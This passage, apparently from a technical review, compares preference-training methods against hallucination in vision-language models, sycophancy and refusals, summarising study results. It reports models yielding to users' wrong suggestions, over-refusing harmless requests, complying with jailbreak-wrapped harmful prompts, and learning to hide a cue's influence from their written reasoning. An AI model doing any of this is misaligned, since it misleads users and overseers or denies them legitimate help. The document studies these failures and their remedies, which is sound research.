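### Reading the picture or spotting the damage?

The image-preference loss allows another shortcut, shown in the last row of the numerical example. A model could learn to recognise blur and make any specific answer less likely when it detects it. This would lower the loss a lot without changing how well the model reads clear pictures. When the answer is short, this shortcut can lower the loss more than better reading of clear pictures can, because the probability of "white" can rise only from 60% to 100% with the intact picture but can fall almost to zero with the damaged one.

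Wu and colleagues make this objection to cropped and noisy images, which they think a model can reject just for looking unrealistic. The available comparisons only partly support them. Wang and colleagues got their best results from crops of 0–20% of the image, which cut the share of Object HalBench answers with a hallucination to 27.0%. Unrelated photographs, which are undamaged, gave 40.7%, so an image that is too easy to rule out is a poor training example even if it looks realistic.

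Liu and colleagues tried five kinds of negative image with both mDPO and their own method. Noisy images, similar photographs and synthetic pictures all worked better than black or cropped images. If the model had mainly learned to detect noise, the noisy images should have done worse. But Luo and colleagues found that heavier blur, which is easier to detect, worked better for LLaVA. They trained on blur, blocks and object replacements together, so their results don't show how much the replacements contributed.

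Replacing or removing one object makes detecting the edit less useful, because the rest of the picture still looks normal. *LPOI* (2025) does this by masking only the key object. *HII-DPO* (2026) also supports careful editing, arguing that random crops often lose the surroundings that trigger the language prior.

Deng and colleagues tested edited images most thoroughly. They replaced the synthetic negative images in an existing dataset with edited copies of the originals, changing one object, attribute or relation. On a standard measure of image similarity, the edited images scored 94.72 against their originals, compared with 72.88 for the synthetic ones. With mDPO, the switch raised the average score by 0.54 points on LLaVA-OneVision and 0.38 on another model. But DPO, which never uses the negative image, gained 1.11 points on LLaVA-OneVision from the same switch. The researchers had also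 rewritten the rejected answers to match the edits, so better text may explain much of the benefit.

Their results on distorted pictures don't settle the question either. mDPO with synthetic negatives raised one model's score on these pictures from 55.96 to 60.40 and lowered LLaVA-OneVision's from 66.16 to 63.03, and each model's score on undistorted pictures moved in the same direction. These models had not trained on blurred negatives, so there is no particular reason to expect that they learned to detect blur. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would train one model on blur and another on edits, then give both mildly blurred or noisy pictures whose content is still readable.

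A symmetric loss removes the incentive to detect damage. Liu and colleagues take two similar images, m and m′, with correct answers y and y′. They apply DPO twice, preferring y to y′ with the first image and y′ to y with the second. Always preferring y helps in the first comparison and hurts equally in the second, so it can't lower the total loss. Detecting that m′ looks odd doesn't help either if it makes both answers less likely by the same factor. Each comparison uses a single image, so the prompt-only terms cancel as in ordinary DPO.

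Wu and colleagues used a different symmetric loss and trained on about 11,000 pairs of images that differ in one detail, such as an object, a colour or a count. LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B improved by an average of 8.59% with this loss and by 5.98% with a one-sided version. DPO on the same data improved it by 4.70%, while SFT on both images with their correct answers made it 1.96% worse. The symmetric loss helped most on benchmarks where removing the images lowered scores the most, which we would expect if the model had learned to rely more on the images.

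Even then, if m′ is always an edited image and y′ always a rewritten answer, the model could learn a shortcut by matching traces of editing in the picture with traces of rewriting in the text. *DreamRealm* (2026) avoids rewriting the answer by editing the picture to make a hallucinated answer true. For the polar bear, this would mean painting the bear brown so that "brown" becomes the correct answer. The typical answer would then sometimes be correct, but only for edited pictures unless the dataset also contained photographs of real brown bears.

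## Are the provoked errors the ones the model makes on its own?

Training can reduce the errors that developers provoke and still leave the model's usual mistakes in place. Suppose a model shown a picture of a polar bear calls it brown in 30% of its answers and purple in one in a million. Users benefit if training cuts "brown" to 3%, but they won't notice if it makes "purple" a thousand times rarer. The second change still lowers the DPO loss more, because the loss depends on the ratio by which a probability changes, not on how large the probability was. With β = 0.1 and no change in the chosen answer's probability, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585 in the first case and to 0.406 in the second.

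Provoked errors can be unrepresentative because the model rarely makes them on its own, as with the answer "purple". They can also be common mistakes in wording unfamiliar to the model, as when another model writes the false caption. Or they can have a different cause from the model's own errors. A model that answers "brown" when the photograph is hidden is guessing from its prior, but the same model may call a visible polar bear a sheep because it misreads the shape. Training it not to guess wouldn't help it recognise the shape.

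### Errors the model would almost never make

Training against a very unlikely answer can strengthen the errors a model makes on its own. When gradient descent lowers one word's log-probability, it also raises the raw score of every other word in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them, which may itself be an error, gets the largest increase.

The table shows one training step of the same size against two different words. "Purple" starts with a probability close to zero.

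| | Brown | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After a step against "purple" | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| After a step against "brown" | 44% | 44% | 12% |

DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, and when both answers are one word long, this push exactly cancels the boost to the other words. In longer answers, the two effects no longer cancel after the texts diverge, because the later words follow different contexts.

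Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to explain why DPO often works better on a model's own answers, which are less likely to start with a very low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the effect in vision-language models to "easy negatives", answers the model already ranks as worse. DPO has no built-in protection against improbable negatives because every pair starts with the same gradient weight.

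*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the downward push on a rejected answer only when that answer is already very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* instead adds the rejected answers to the training data before DPO, so they are less improbable when DPO pushes them down. This reduces squeezing by first teaching the model to make the mistake more often, but it doesn't make a rare error representative of the errors the model makes on its own.

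Developers can also check how common an error is before training on it, as *HII-DPO* does. The researchers mask an object, such as the sink in a kitchen, and have the model describe the picture ten times. They keep the picture only if at least five descriptions mention the missing object. The model writes both answers for the training pair, and an object detector identifies sentences that mention something absent. The two answers are identical up to the sentence where one mentions an absent object. The training prompt includes the masked picture, so the error is common for the prompt that the pair uses.

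This method reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench answers that contained a hallucination from 52.7% to 4.0%. But SENTINEL, an earlier method that compares sentences in a similar way without the masked pictures, reached 5.5%, so the frequency check may add little on ordinary images.

The advantage was larger on a separate set of about 800 masked pictures, chosen because several models tended to name the missing object in them. LLaVA-1.5-7B named the missing object in 68.6% of descriptions before training, 38.8% after SENTINEL and 18.8% after HII-DPO. This test favours HII-DPO because it closely resembles the training data.

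Even here, the 13-billion-parameter model improved more in its descriptions than in its answers to direct questions. It named the missing object in 17.5% of descriptions, down from 67.9%. When asked directly whether the object was there, it still said "yes" 43.8% of the time, down from 69.5%.

### Common errors in unfamiliar words

Yang and colleagues define on-policy by an answer's probability before training, which depends on both how often the model makes an error and how it words it. A model may often call polar bears brown but almost never phrase it as GPT-4V would. Training against GPT-4V's sentence may still reduce the error in the model's own words, but only if the training generalizes across wordings.

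The definition is also awkward for captions, because any particular hundred-word caption is extremely improbable, even one the model writes. Yang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token.

Their theoretical argument is mainly about *chosen* answers. DPO's ideal target only rescales the starting probabilities, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. An answer that starts near zero has a similar problem in practice. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a corrected caption from −200 to −150. With β = 0.1, this alone adds 5 to the margin and cuts the gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.007. The pair then has almost no influence on training, although the model still has practically no chance of writing the caption.

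Their remedy, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), changes the model before DPO begins. The model first answers 4,800 prompts about images, and GPT-4V corrects the hallucinated sentences with as few changes as possible. SFT then trains the model on these corrected answers and on good answers from an existing dataset, so that it becomes more likely to produce both. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model, also uses it as the reference, and trains the model to prefer both kinds of good answer to the original model's answer. The DPO stage also includes mDPO's image-preference and anchor losses.

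The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column is the share of the objects really present that the model mentioned.

| Training | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (%) | Object HalBench answers with a hallucination (%) | Real objects mentioned on AMBER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 51.6 |
| SFT only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 52.8 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 48.0 |
| Both | 11.6 | 13.0 | 47.9 |

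SFT and DPO together did much better than either alone. Yang and colleagues measured the likelihood of GPT-4V's corrections on 200 heavily revised answers and found that DPO without the SFT stage barely changed it, as the argument predicts. DPO alone still more than halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench. Much of that improvement probably came from making the rejected answers, which were the model's own errors, less likely.

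Some of the improvement also came from describing less. Both versions with DPO mentioned fewer real objects than the untrained model, while SFT alone slightly increased the number. Separately, removing the image-preference loss from the full method raised the share of AMBER descriptions that got stuck in repetition from 0.6% to 15.7%.

This ablation can't show whether rejected answers need to be on-policy, because the original model wrote them in every DPO run. An experiment in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* has the same limitation. After an initial round of training, the researchers paired the same rejected answers with either the model's own best answers or the dataset's reference answers as the chosen ones. The trained model hallucinated in 13.7% of its Object HalBench answers when the chosen answers were its own and 24.3% when they were the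 reference answers.

The paper also offers a proof that off-policy training leaves the dominant hallucination in place, but the proof is inconclusive. It covers only training a model to reproduce a target word, with no rejected answer. It also compares the hallucinated word only with correct words other than the target, so the target can still become more likely than the hallucinated word.

The proof also contains a sign error. By its own equations, the gap between the hallucinated word and the other correct words narrows instead of widening, although their order stays the same if the steps are small. For example, suppose the target has a probability of 10%, the hallucinated word 60% and another correct word 30%. One step of the size used in the earlier table changes these to 31%, 41% and 28%.

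Yang and colleagues base their argument about rejected answers partly on the poor performance of POVID, which got many of its errors from GPT-4V. In their test, POVID lowered the share of Object HalBench answers containing a hallucination only from 55.7% to 50.7%. But *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* reports that POVID lowered it to 36.7%, and *HII-DPO* reports 33.4%, both from similar starting points. Because these results are so inconsistent, they are weak evidence about where negatives should come from.

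Negatives that match the model's own errors in frequency and wording aren't necessarily the best ones for training. Pi and colleagues found that ordinary answers to clean images, which match both, made slightly worse negatives than answers to noisy images. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) suggests that this is because two answers from the same model often share its factual biases, so comparing them can miss the errors that training should correct.

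### Errors that begin in the image encoder

If the model misreads the image, provoking its language prior targets the wrong part of the process. *Beyond Language Priors* argues that this is often what happens when models give short answers. The researchers made small changes to images, hardly noticeable to a person, that reversed the model's answer about whether an object was present. They then trained the model to match a text more closely to the original image than to the altered one. For each text, the contrastive part of the loss is

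−log σ( (s⁺ − s⁻) / τ )

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the embeddings of the text and the original image, s⁻ is the same measure for the altered image, and τ is a constant. The formula resembles DPO's, but it compares embeddings instead of answer probabilities. The researchers added an SFT loss to preserve the model's ability to write.

They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in several ways with 6,000 examples each. These are the average accuracies on POPE's three sets of questions.

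| Training | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.842 |
| SFT | 0.851 |
| DPO | 0.849 |
| Contrastive method, language-prior negatives | 0.849 |
| Contrastive method, altered images | 0.881 |

The language-prior negatives did no better than SFT. But GPT-5.5 wrote them, so they may also have differed from the model's own errors in wording or frequency, and we can't tell from the experiment which mismatch mattered. The loss also compares one text with two images, so it has no obvious place for a false caption.

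Using images as negatives wasn't enough either. When the researchers paired each original with an unrelated photograph, average accuracy fell to 0.679, well below the untrained model's. An unrelated photograph differs from the original in so many ways that it gives the model little indication of which visual details matter.

POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects are also similar to the task for which the researchers altered the images. The benefit almost disappeared on open-ended descriptions, where the share of Object HalBench answers with a hallucination fell only from 56.8% to 56.2%. The researchers attribute this to language priors having more influence on long answers. Accuracy on counting questions did improve, from 67.3% to 70.5%, without any training on them.

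The researchers also changed the quality of the visual input to test whether poor vision causes hallucinations. POPE accuracy fell to 0.739 with noisy images and 0.751 with low-resolution ones, and it rose to 0.864 with a stronger image encoder. Better vision therefore prevents some errors, but this doesn't rule out the prior as a cause, because a model with less visual information has to rely more on its prior.

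### Does the model see the evidence but fail to use it?

A model may also attend to the right evidence and still answer incorrectly. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this a failure of perceptual processing rather than perception. The study asked LLaVA-1.5-7B questions about text in photographs and measured how much attention it gave the relevant region. Even when average attention inside that region was more than 14 times the average outside it, the model answered only 66.3% of questions correctly.

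Their method elicits two kinds of preference pair from the model. For the first kind, they find the image region the model attends to most. The model gives the chosen answer when shown the image plus an enlarged crop of this region, and the rejected answer when shown the image with the region partly erased. In training, they pair both answers with the original image. For the second kind, the model gives the chosen answer from the clean image, using visual contrastive decoding, and the rejected answer from a noisy copy. In training, they pair both answers with the noisy copy to teach the model to cope with poor images.

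On the text questions with well-placed attention, accuracy rose to 70.1%. The average POPE score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 85.1 to 87.4. It reached 85.3 with only the crop pairs and 85.8 with only the noise pairs. This suggests that the two kinds of pair correct partly different weaknesses, though using both also provides more training data. The method also helped a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reducing the share of its AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination from 29.0% to 24.9%. With DPO on human-corrected pairs, the share was 29.3%.

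Zhang, Li and colleagues also report that their pairs fit the model better than the human-corrected ones. On a measure called implicit preference strength, the crop pairs averaged 12.4 and the human-corrected pairs averaged −58.5. A positive value seems to mean that the untrained model already gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. If so, the model gave the error a higher probability than the better answer in only 8.5% of the crop pairs. Such pairs are easy to learn from, but most don't contain a mistake the model was likely to make.

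Zou, Deng and colleagues (*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, 2026) likewise distinguish relying too much on the prior from making too little use of visual evidence. They used the model's own attention to find relevant regions, then warped the image to enlarge them. This required no training and raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 49.3% to 58.1% on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, and from 85.3% to 87.5% on POPE. They conclude that the model had often detected the evidence but given it too little weight.

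But enlarging a region also gives the encoder more detail. A bus number that was too small to read may become legible, in which case the original error was a failure of perception. A model's attention to a region doesn't show that it could resolve the details there. The largest gains came on tests with a lot of small text, which a failure of perception would explain at least as well. The same objection applies to the enlarged crops in P2-DPO.

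Zou and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called Oriented Pickup Preference Optimization (OPPO). It adds a loss that compares one correct answer under three versions of the image:

−log σ( β₁ [ r_strong − r_original ] ) − log σ( β₂ [ r_original − r_weak ] )

Each r is the answer's log-ratio given one version of the image. The strong version enlarges the relevant regions, and the weak one adds noise. The loss extends mDPO's image comparison by training the model to make a correct answer more likely as the evidence gets clearer. This loss doesn't use provoked answers, though the full method also includes ordinary DPO.

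OPPO cut the share of Object HalBench answers containing a hallucination from 11.3% to 4.3% on LLaVA-NeXT, a later model than LLaVA-1.5. Without the image-comparison loss, the rate was 9.0%. When Zou and colleagues shifted the enlarged regions at random, so that the regions often missed the relevant evidence, the rate still fell to 7.5%. About half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on enlarging the right part of the picture.

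They also compared the average log-probabilities of accurate and hallucinated answers before and after training. OPPO widened the gap in favour of accurate answers by 0.50 when the model could see the image and by 0.51 when it had only the text. The model had learned to prefer the accurate answers just as strongly without any visual evidence, which raises the problem of unconditional preferences.

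Training also lowered the model's accuracy on KIE-HVQA, a test of reading text in documents, from 43.5% to 31.6%. Ordinary DPO lowered it further, to 29.0%. Zou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the test's long instructions, which a small model may follow less well after this kind of training.

### Is one bias behind most hallucinations?

These results make a single cause of the errors unlikely. Altered images helped with short answers but hardly changed descriptions, while HII-DPO's language-prior errors helped more with descriptions than with yes-or-no answers. *When Visual Signals Mislead* also found that the strength of the prior barely predicted which attributes a model would hallucinate.

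The causes can also combine. A model that sees a blurry white shape may call it a sink if the scene is a kitchen and a boat if the scene is a lake. Better vision would prevent both errors, and a weaker prior might too, so assigning each error to just one cause would be misleading.

Developers could still test a sample of natural errors before deciding how to provoke more. If the model gives the same wrong answer with the image hidden, the prior is probably involved, and negatives elicited by hiding the image are likely to be relevant. If enlarging the object corrects the answer, the model may not have seen it clearly. Hiding the image would then produce negatives that miss part of the problem, and a better encoder or a higher-resolution image might help more than preference training.

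## Does training on provoked agreement reduce sycophancy?

A hallucination can have several causes, and developers may provoke the wrong one. Sycophancy looks simpler because its trigger is a sentence they can add or leave out. If a model usually answers a question correctly but gets it wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer, the suggestion is probably the cause.

### Building a pair

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues give a simple example. The clean prompt asks "What is 2+2?" and offers two options, (A) 5 and (B) 4. The wrapped prompt begins with "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and then asks the same question.

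If the model answers "B" to the clean prompt and "A" to the wrapped one, the training example is the wrapped prompt with "B" as the chosen answer and "A" as the rejected one. Nobody has to grade the answers, because the method assumes the answer to the clean prompt is better.

Suppose the model initially picks A 60% of the time on the wrapped prompt, and training raises B from 40% to 90%. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.571, and DPO still pushes the two answers apart with 87% of its initial strength. SFT on "B" would be down to 17%, because its gradient shrinks as the probability of B approaches 1. DPO therefore keeps lowering the probability of A long after the model has mostly stopped choosing it. *Rethinking DPO* adds that the logarithm magnifies small changes in an unlikely answer's probability, so the rejected answer can come to dominate training.

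The pair is less useful if the user's opinion doesn't sway the model. If both answers are just "B", their log-ratios cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair. If both explain B in different words, DPO makes one correct explanation less likely relative to the other.

### Does the rejected answer help?

Irpan and colleagues compared DPO with two methods that have no rejected answers. One of these, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), uses SFT to train the model to give the clean answer to the wrapped prompt. BCT and DPO use the same source of good answers, so comparing them nearly isolates the value of including the provoked answer as a rejected answer.

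Activation consistency training (ACT) doesn't train on answers at all. It trains the model to process the wrapped prompt as the original model processed the clean one, by minimising the average over layers ℓ and token positions t of

‖ h_θ,ℓ,t(wrapped) − h_0,ℓ,t(clean) ‖²

h_θ is the activation in the model being trained, and h_0 is the activation in the original model. The average covers only the final tokens that both prompts share, which start at "What is 2+2?" in the example. The researchers first tried copying the clean activations directly into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, as it read wrapped prompts. This raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%.

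They trained on science and reasoning questions and tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested. The second is the percentage it answered correctly on the same exam when the user suggested nothing.

| Model | Untrained | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
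| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

On Gemma 2 2B, DPO beat BCT by 10.3 points. On the other four models it trailed BCT by 7.0 to 16.2 points, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025, it increased sycophancy. The share of questions on which Flash gave the user's wrong answer rose from 14.0% to 27.0%, while its accuracy when the user suggested no answer barely changed. The margins of error are about one point. The researchers searched over learning rates and reported the best run for each method, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain these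 results.

The paper doesn't explain the failure. One possibility is that users' opinions rarely swayed Flash, so most of its "rejected" answers were correct. In their refusal experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only the prompts where the added text changed the model's behaviour, but they mention no such filter for sycophancy. The results fit this explanation. DPO raised the score of the initially most sycophantic model by 23.1 points and those of the middle three by 1.5 to 4.7 points, but lowered that of the least sycophantic by 13.0 points. However, five models of different sizes and generations are weak evidence, and uninformative pairs explain a lack of improvement more easily than a 13-point drop. Repeating the Flash experiment with only the pairs where the opinion changed the answer would test this explanation.

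Even so, the provoked answers clearly helped only the smallest model, which had agreed with the user about half the time. For the others, imitating the clean answer was enough, as long as the model had written that answer itself. When the researchers instead trained Flash on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

### When the user is right

The user's suggestion was always wrong in both this training data and the sycophancy test. A model could therefore score perfectly on the test by never picking the answer the user names, and its accuracy on questions without a suggestion wouldn't reveal this.

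Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, built a benchmark called MM-SY, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question about a picture and the user then proposes a different answer. The user proposes a wrong answer if the model was right, and the right answer if it was wrong. They tried three remedies for sycophancy on LLaVA-1.5-7B, including a prompt telling the model to be confident.

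| Method | Gives in to a wrong suggestion (%) | Accepts a valid correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Prompt | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| SFT | 25.4 | 42.1 |
| DPO | 5.4 | 1.7 |

DPO nearly eliminated sycophancy, but the model also stopped accepting valid corrections. The untrained model had accepted almost all of them only because it accepted almost everything. The difference between the columns is more informative because it measures how much more readily the model yields when the user is right than when the user is wrong. This difference was 4.0 points before training and 16.7 after SFT. After DPO it was −3.7, so the model was slightly less willing to yield when the user was right.

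The training data included valid corrections, weighted equally in the loss, but neither this nor a thorough search over training settings solved the problem. The cause may be the answers, which Li, Ji and colleagues produced by filling in templates such as "Sorry, I stick with my original answer" instead of eliciting them from the model. All the chosen answers they print refuse the user and all the rejected ones give way, so the model may have learned only to prefer the wording of a refusal. The comparison with SFT is also uneven, because DPO used 10,000 synthetic dialogues and SFT used 1,000 of them mixed with 664,000 ordinary examples.

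After training, the model's upper layers paid more attention to the image, especially with DPO. This doesn't show that training fixed the cause of sycophancy, because the version that attended most to the image almost never accepted a correction that the image supported. Directly strengthening the upper layers' attention to the image, without training, had a similar but milder effect. The model gave in to fewer wrong suggestions (64.4%) and accepted fewer valid corrections (67.0%).

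Developers can include examples in which the user is right, so that the preferred answer is sometimes to agree. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) builds two preference pairs from each trivia question, and the chosen answer corrects the user's opinion when it is wrong and agrees when it is right. A control run uses the same prompts but shuffles which answer is chosen, which helps separate the effect of the preference from that of extra training. The problem isn't specific to DPO, since *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports it for consistency training.

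### Following a cue without mentioning it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model notes in its reasoning that the user prefers A and then answers A, a reader can see what may have gone wrong. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that BCT can remove such notes from the reasoning while the user's opinion still influences the answer.

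BCT trains the model to reproduce its whole response to the clean prompt. The clean prompt contains no opinion for that response to mention, so training discourages the model from mentioning one. If the model later follows an opinion anyway, it has learned not to mention it.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on questions accompanied by someone else's argument for a wrong option. They then tested the models on very hard exam questions with this cue and five others, including a user's suggestion and a set of wrongly answered examples. To check whether the models hid a cue's influence, they looked only at questions where adding the cue had switched the model's answer to the one the cue favoured. On these questions, BCT substantially reduced how often both models mentioned the cue, including on average across the five cues not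 used in training. The same training on clean prompts alone didn't have this effect.

Some of these switches would have happened by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If BCT removes most of the cue's influence, chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining switches, and the model has no reason to mention the cue when it switches by chance. This can't fully explain the drop in mentions, because mentions also fell for GPT OSS 20B, even though BCT didn't significantly reduce its average switching rate on the five new cues.

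Their remedy, rate matching, compares how often the model picks the cue's answer with and without the cue. The model answers each version of a question 128 times, and reinforcement learning gives each answer to the version with the cue a reward of

−(p − p_ref) · (T − p)

Here p is the share of answers that follow the cue when it is present, and p_ref is the share that give the cue's answer when it is absent. T is 1 if a given answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model picks the cue's answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. Once p equals p_ref, every reward is zero.

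Rate matching also trains against provoked agreement, but it penalises the choice of option instead of the text. The model can write that the user prefers A, as long as this doesn't change its answer. In the experiments, BCT reduced cue-following more than rate matching did on the cue used in training. On the other five cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, and only rate matching lowered average cue-following with GPT OSS. Rate matching mostly preserved mentions of the cue, although GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue less often. It needed only 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but generating 256 answers to each one took much more computation.

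Imran and colleagues didn't test DPO. Its preference pairs could easily cause the same problem, because the rejected answer may include "You're right about A" while the chosen answer never mentions the user's view. DPO would then directly train the model not to mention that view.

### Advice without a correct answer

Some questions have no clean version. If a user describes a quarrel with a friend and asks who was in the wrong, removing the user's point of view removes most of the question. The model's answer to a clean version may also be sycophantic. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that selecting training data by the consistency of a model's answers amplified sycophancy but reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Africa and Mani attribute this to sycophancy being a more consistent behaviour.

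Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, built pairs for this kind of advice by provoking *good* answers. Their method, PlurPO, has the model answer each account of a conflict ten times. Some answers are ordinary replies, while for others the model writes from the perspective of someone else involved or first retells the story from another person's point of view. A frozen copy of the model then plays the user and three other people affected, each of whom can veto an answer. In each pair, the chosen answer has no vetoes and the rejected one has at least one.

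The rejected answers were therefore not elicited as negative examples, though many probably reflect the model's default behaviour. In a sample of 500 answers from the first round, 394 clearly endorsed the user's actions and 43 clearly challenged them. The simulated people vetoed about 84% of each kind, so the method doesn't simply reward criticism.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and measured how often it endorsed the user, counting only answers that took a clear side. On general requests for advice, this rate fell from 82.6% to 48.9%, close to the 49.6% for human advisers. But they had tuned the method to match the human rate on other questions from the same source, and the rate was still falling with each round of training when they stopped. For users who said they intended to cause harm, endorsement fell from 52.3% to 2.8%, which is more convincing because the researchers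 kept the same settings. On posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the model excused fewer of the users whom the forum had blamed, but also blamed more of those whom the forum had excused.

PlurPO's loss combines DPO with an SFT term on the chosen answer, and the SFT term seems to have been essential. In the tuning runs, plain DPO left endorsement at 80.2%, and giving the SFT term a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 57.3%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't report results for SFT alone, so it's unclear whether the rejected answers contributed.

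A separate DPO run used answers labelled by whether they took the same side as a human's reply. The model learned to rank every training pair correctly, but its endorsement rate on new questions, which the training was meant to reduce, rose from 82.6% to 89.4%.

### Is sycophancy one default?

Resisting "I think the answer is A" before a question may not help a model resist the same words later in a conversation. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested both positions in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Models trained as assistants abandoned 12–52% of the answers they otherwise got right when the sentence came before the question, and switched to the user's answer on 61–100% of them when it came after they had answered. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that every model tested gave in more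 often when the user's objection named a specific wrong answer.

Irpan and colleagues didn't test multi-turn conversations, and the little evidence on whether such training carries over to them is discouraging. In the rate-matching study, BCT made GPT OSS 20B more likely to follow the only cue that involved an earlier turn. This cue was a wrong answer planted as the model's own, so it tests whether the model sticks to a previous mistake, not whether it gives in to a user. Repeated pushback may have less effect than the first objection. In MM-SY, up to five rounds of pushback raised sycophancy by less than 5% in three untrained models.

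Flattery is less similar to the training examples. A model can maintain that 2+2 is 4 and still tell the user that their reasoning is brilliant, and training on pairs of multiple-choice answers does nothing to discourage this. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work without changing the model's position. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement and praise as distinct behaviours, and *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that different forms of sycophancy may need different remedies.

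In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen3-8B to prefer answers that took no side. The model then gave neutral answers to 96.1% of the statements about harmful intentions, but a model can still convey approval without explicitly agreeing. When a user admitted to cheating on his girlfriend, it told him that his feelings were valid and didn't address the cheating. These studies also didn't test whether training on factual questions improves moral advice. Even PlurPO's developers, who used four datasets, trained a separate model on each.

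Different forms of sycophancy also seem to arise at different points in training. Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of open models, from before assistant training to final release. Before assistant training, every model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and most gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. But these early models mostly kept their answers when a user only said, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models began giving in to that objection with assistant training, in one family as early as SFT.

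*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured responses to rebuttals, agreement with opinions and approval in personal advice in three series of open models. Yao and colleagues also tested one of these series, Tülu 3. After SFT, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. Before assistant training, the models abandoned 59–78% of correct answers when challenged. This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding, but many of the challenges gave reasons or citations, unlike a bare "Are you sure?"

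Yao and colleagues also show why less agreement doesn't necessarily mean less influence. A model changes its answer only if the user's opinion shifts its preference by more than its original answer's lead. Suppose answer B leads answer A by 2 on a log-probability scale. If the user's support for A shifts the balance by 3, the model switches to A. If training increases B's lead to 5, the model keeps B, even though the user's opinion still shifts the balance by 3. Assistant training increased these leads by a factor of about 2 to 20.

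Training on provoked agreement could work the same way, and the scores that Irpan and colleagues report can't rule this out. A larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct, which may partly explain what happened to LLaVA after DPO.

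## Does the approach work for refusals?

Developers correcting sycophancy mainly want to stop a model from agreeing with mistaken users, but with refusals a model can make two opposite errors. It may comply with a harmful request, or it may refuse a harmless one that resembles something harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Researchers call the second error over-refusal. Using provoked compliance as negative training examples reduces harmful answers, but it often makes models refuse more harmless requests too.

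The approach can produce preference pairs for both harmful compliance and over-refusal. For harmful compliance, the clean prompt is a harmful request that the model refuses, and the wrapped prompt adds text that leads it to comply. Training uses the wrapped prompt, with the refusal as the chosen answer and the compliant answer as the rejected one. For over-refusal, the clean prompt might ask how to "stop" a Python process, and the wrapped prompt how to "kill" one. If the model refuses only the wrapped prompt, that refusal becomes the rejected answer, and the helpful reply to the clean prompt becomes the chosen one.

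If every pair is built from a harmful request, the chosen answer is always a refusal, so the model can lower its loss by learning to prefer refusals whatever the request. Such a preference will show up only in tests on harmless requests.

### The cost to harmless requests

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan and colleagues tested DPO, BCT and ACT on refusals as well as sycophancy. They kept only the harmful requests that a model refused in the clean version but answered in the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

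In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of adversarially worded harmful requests that the model answered, so lower is better. The second is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it answered, so higher is better. Each number is an average over two test sets.

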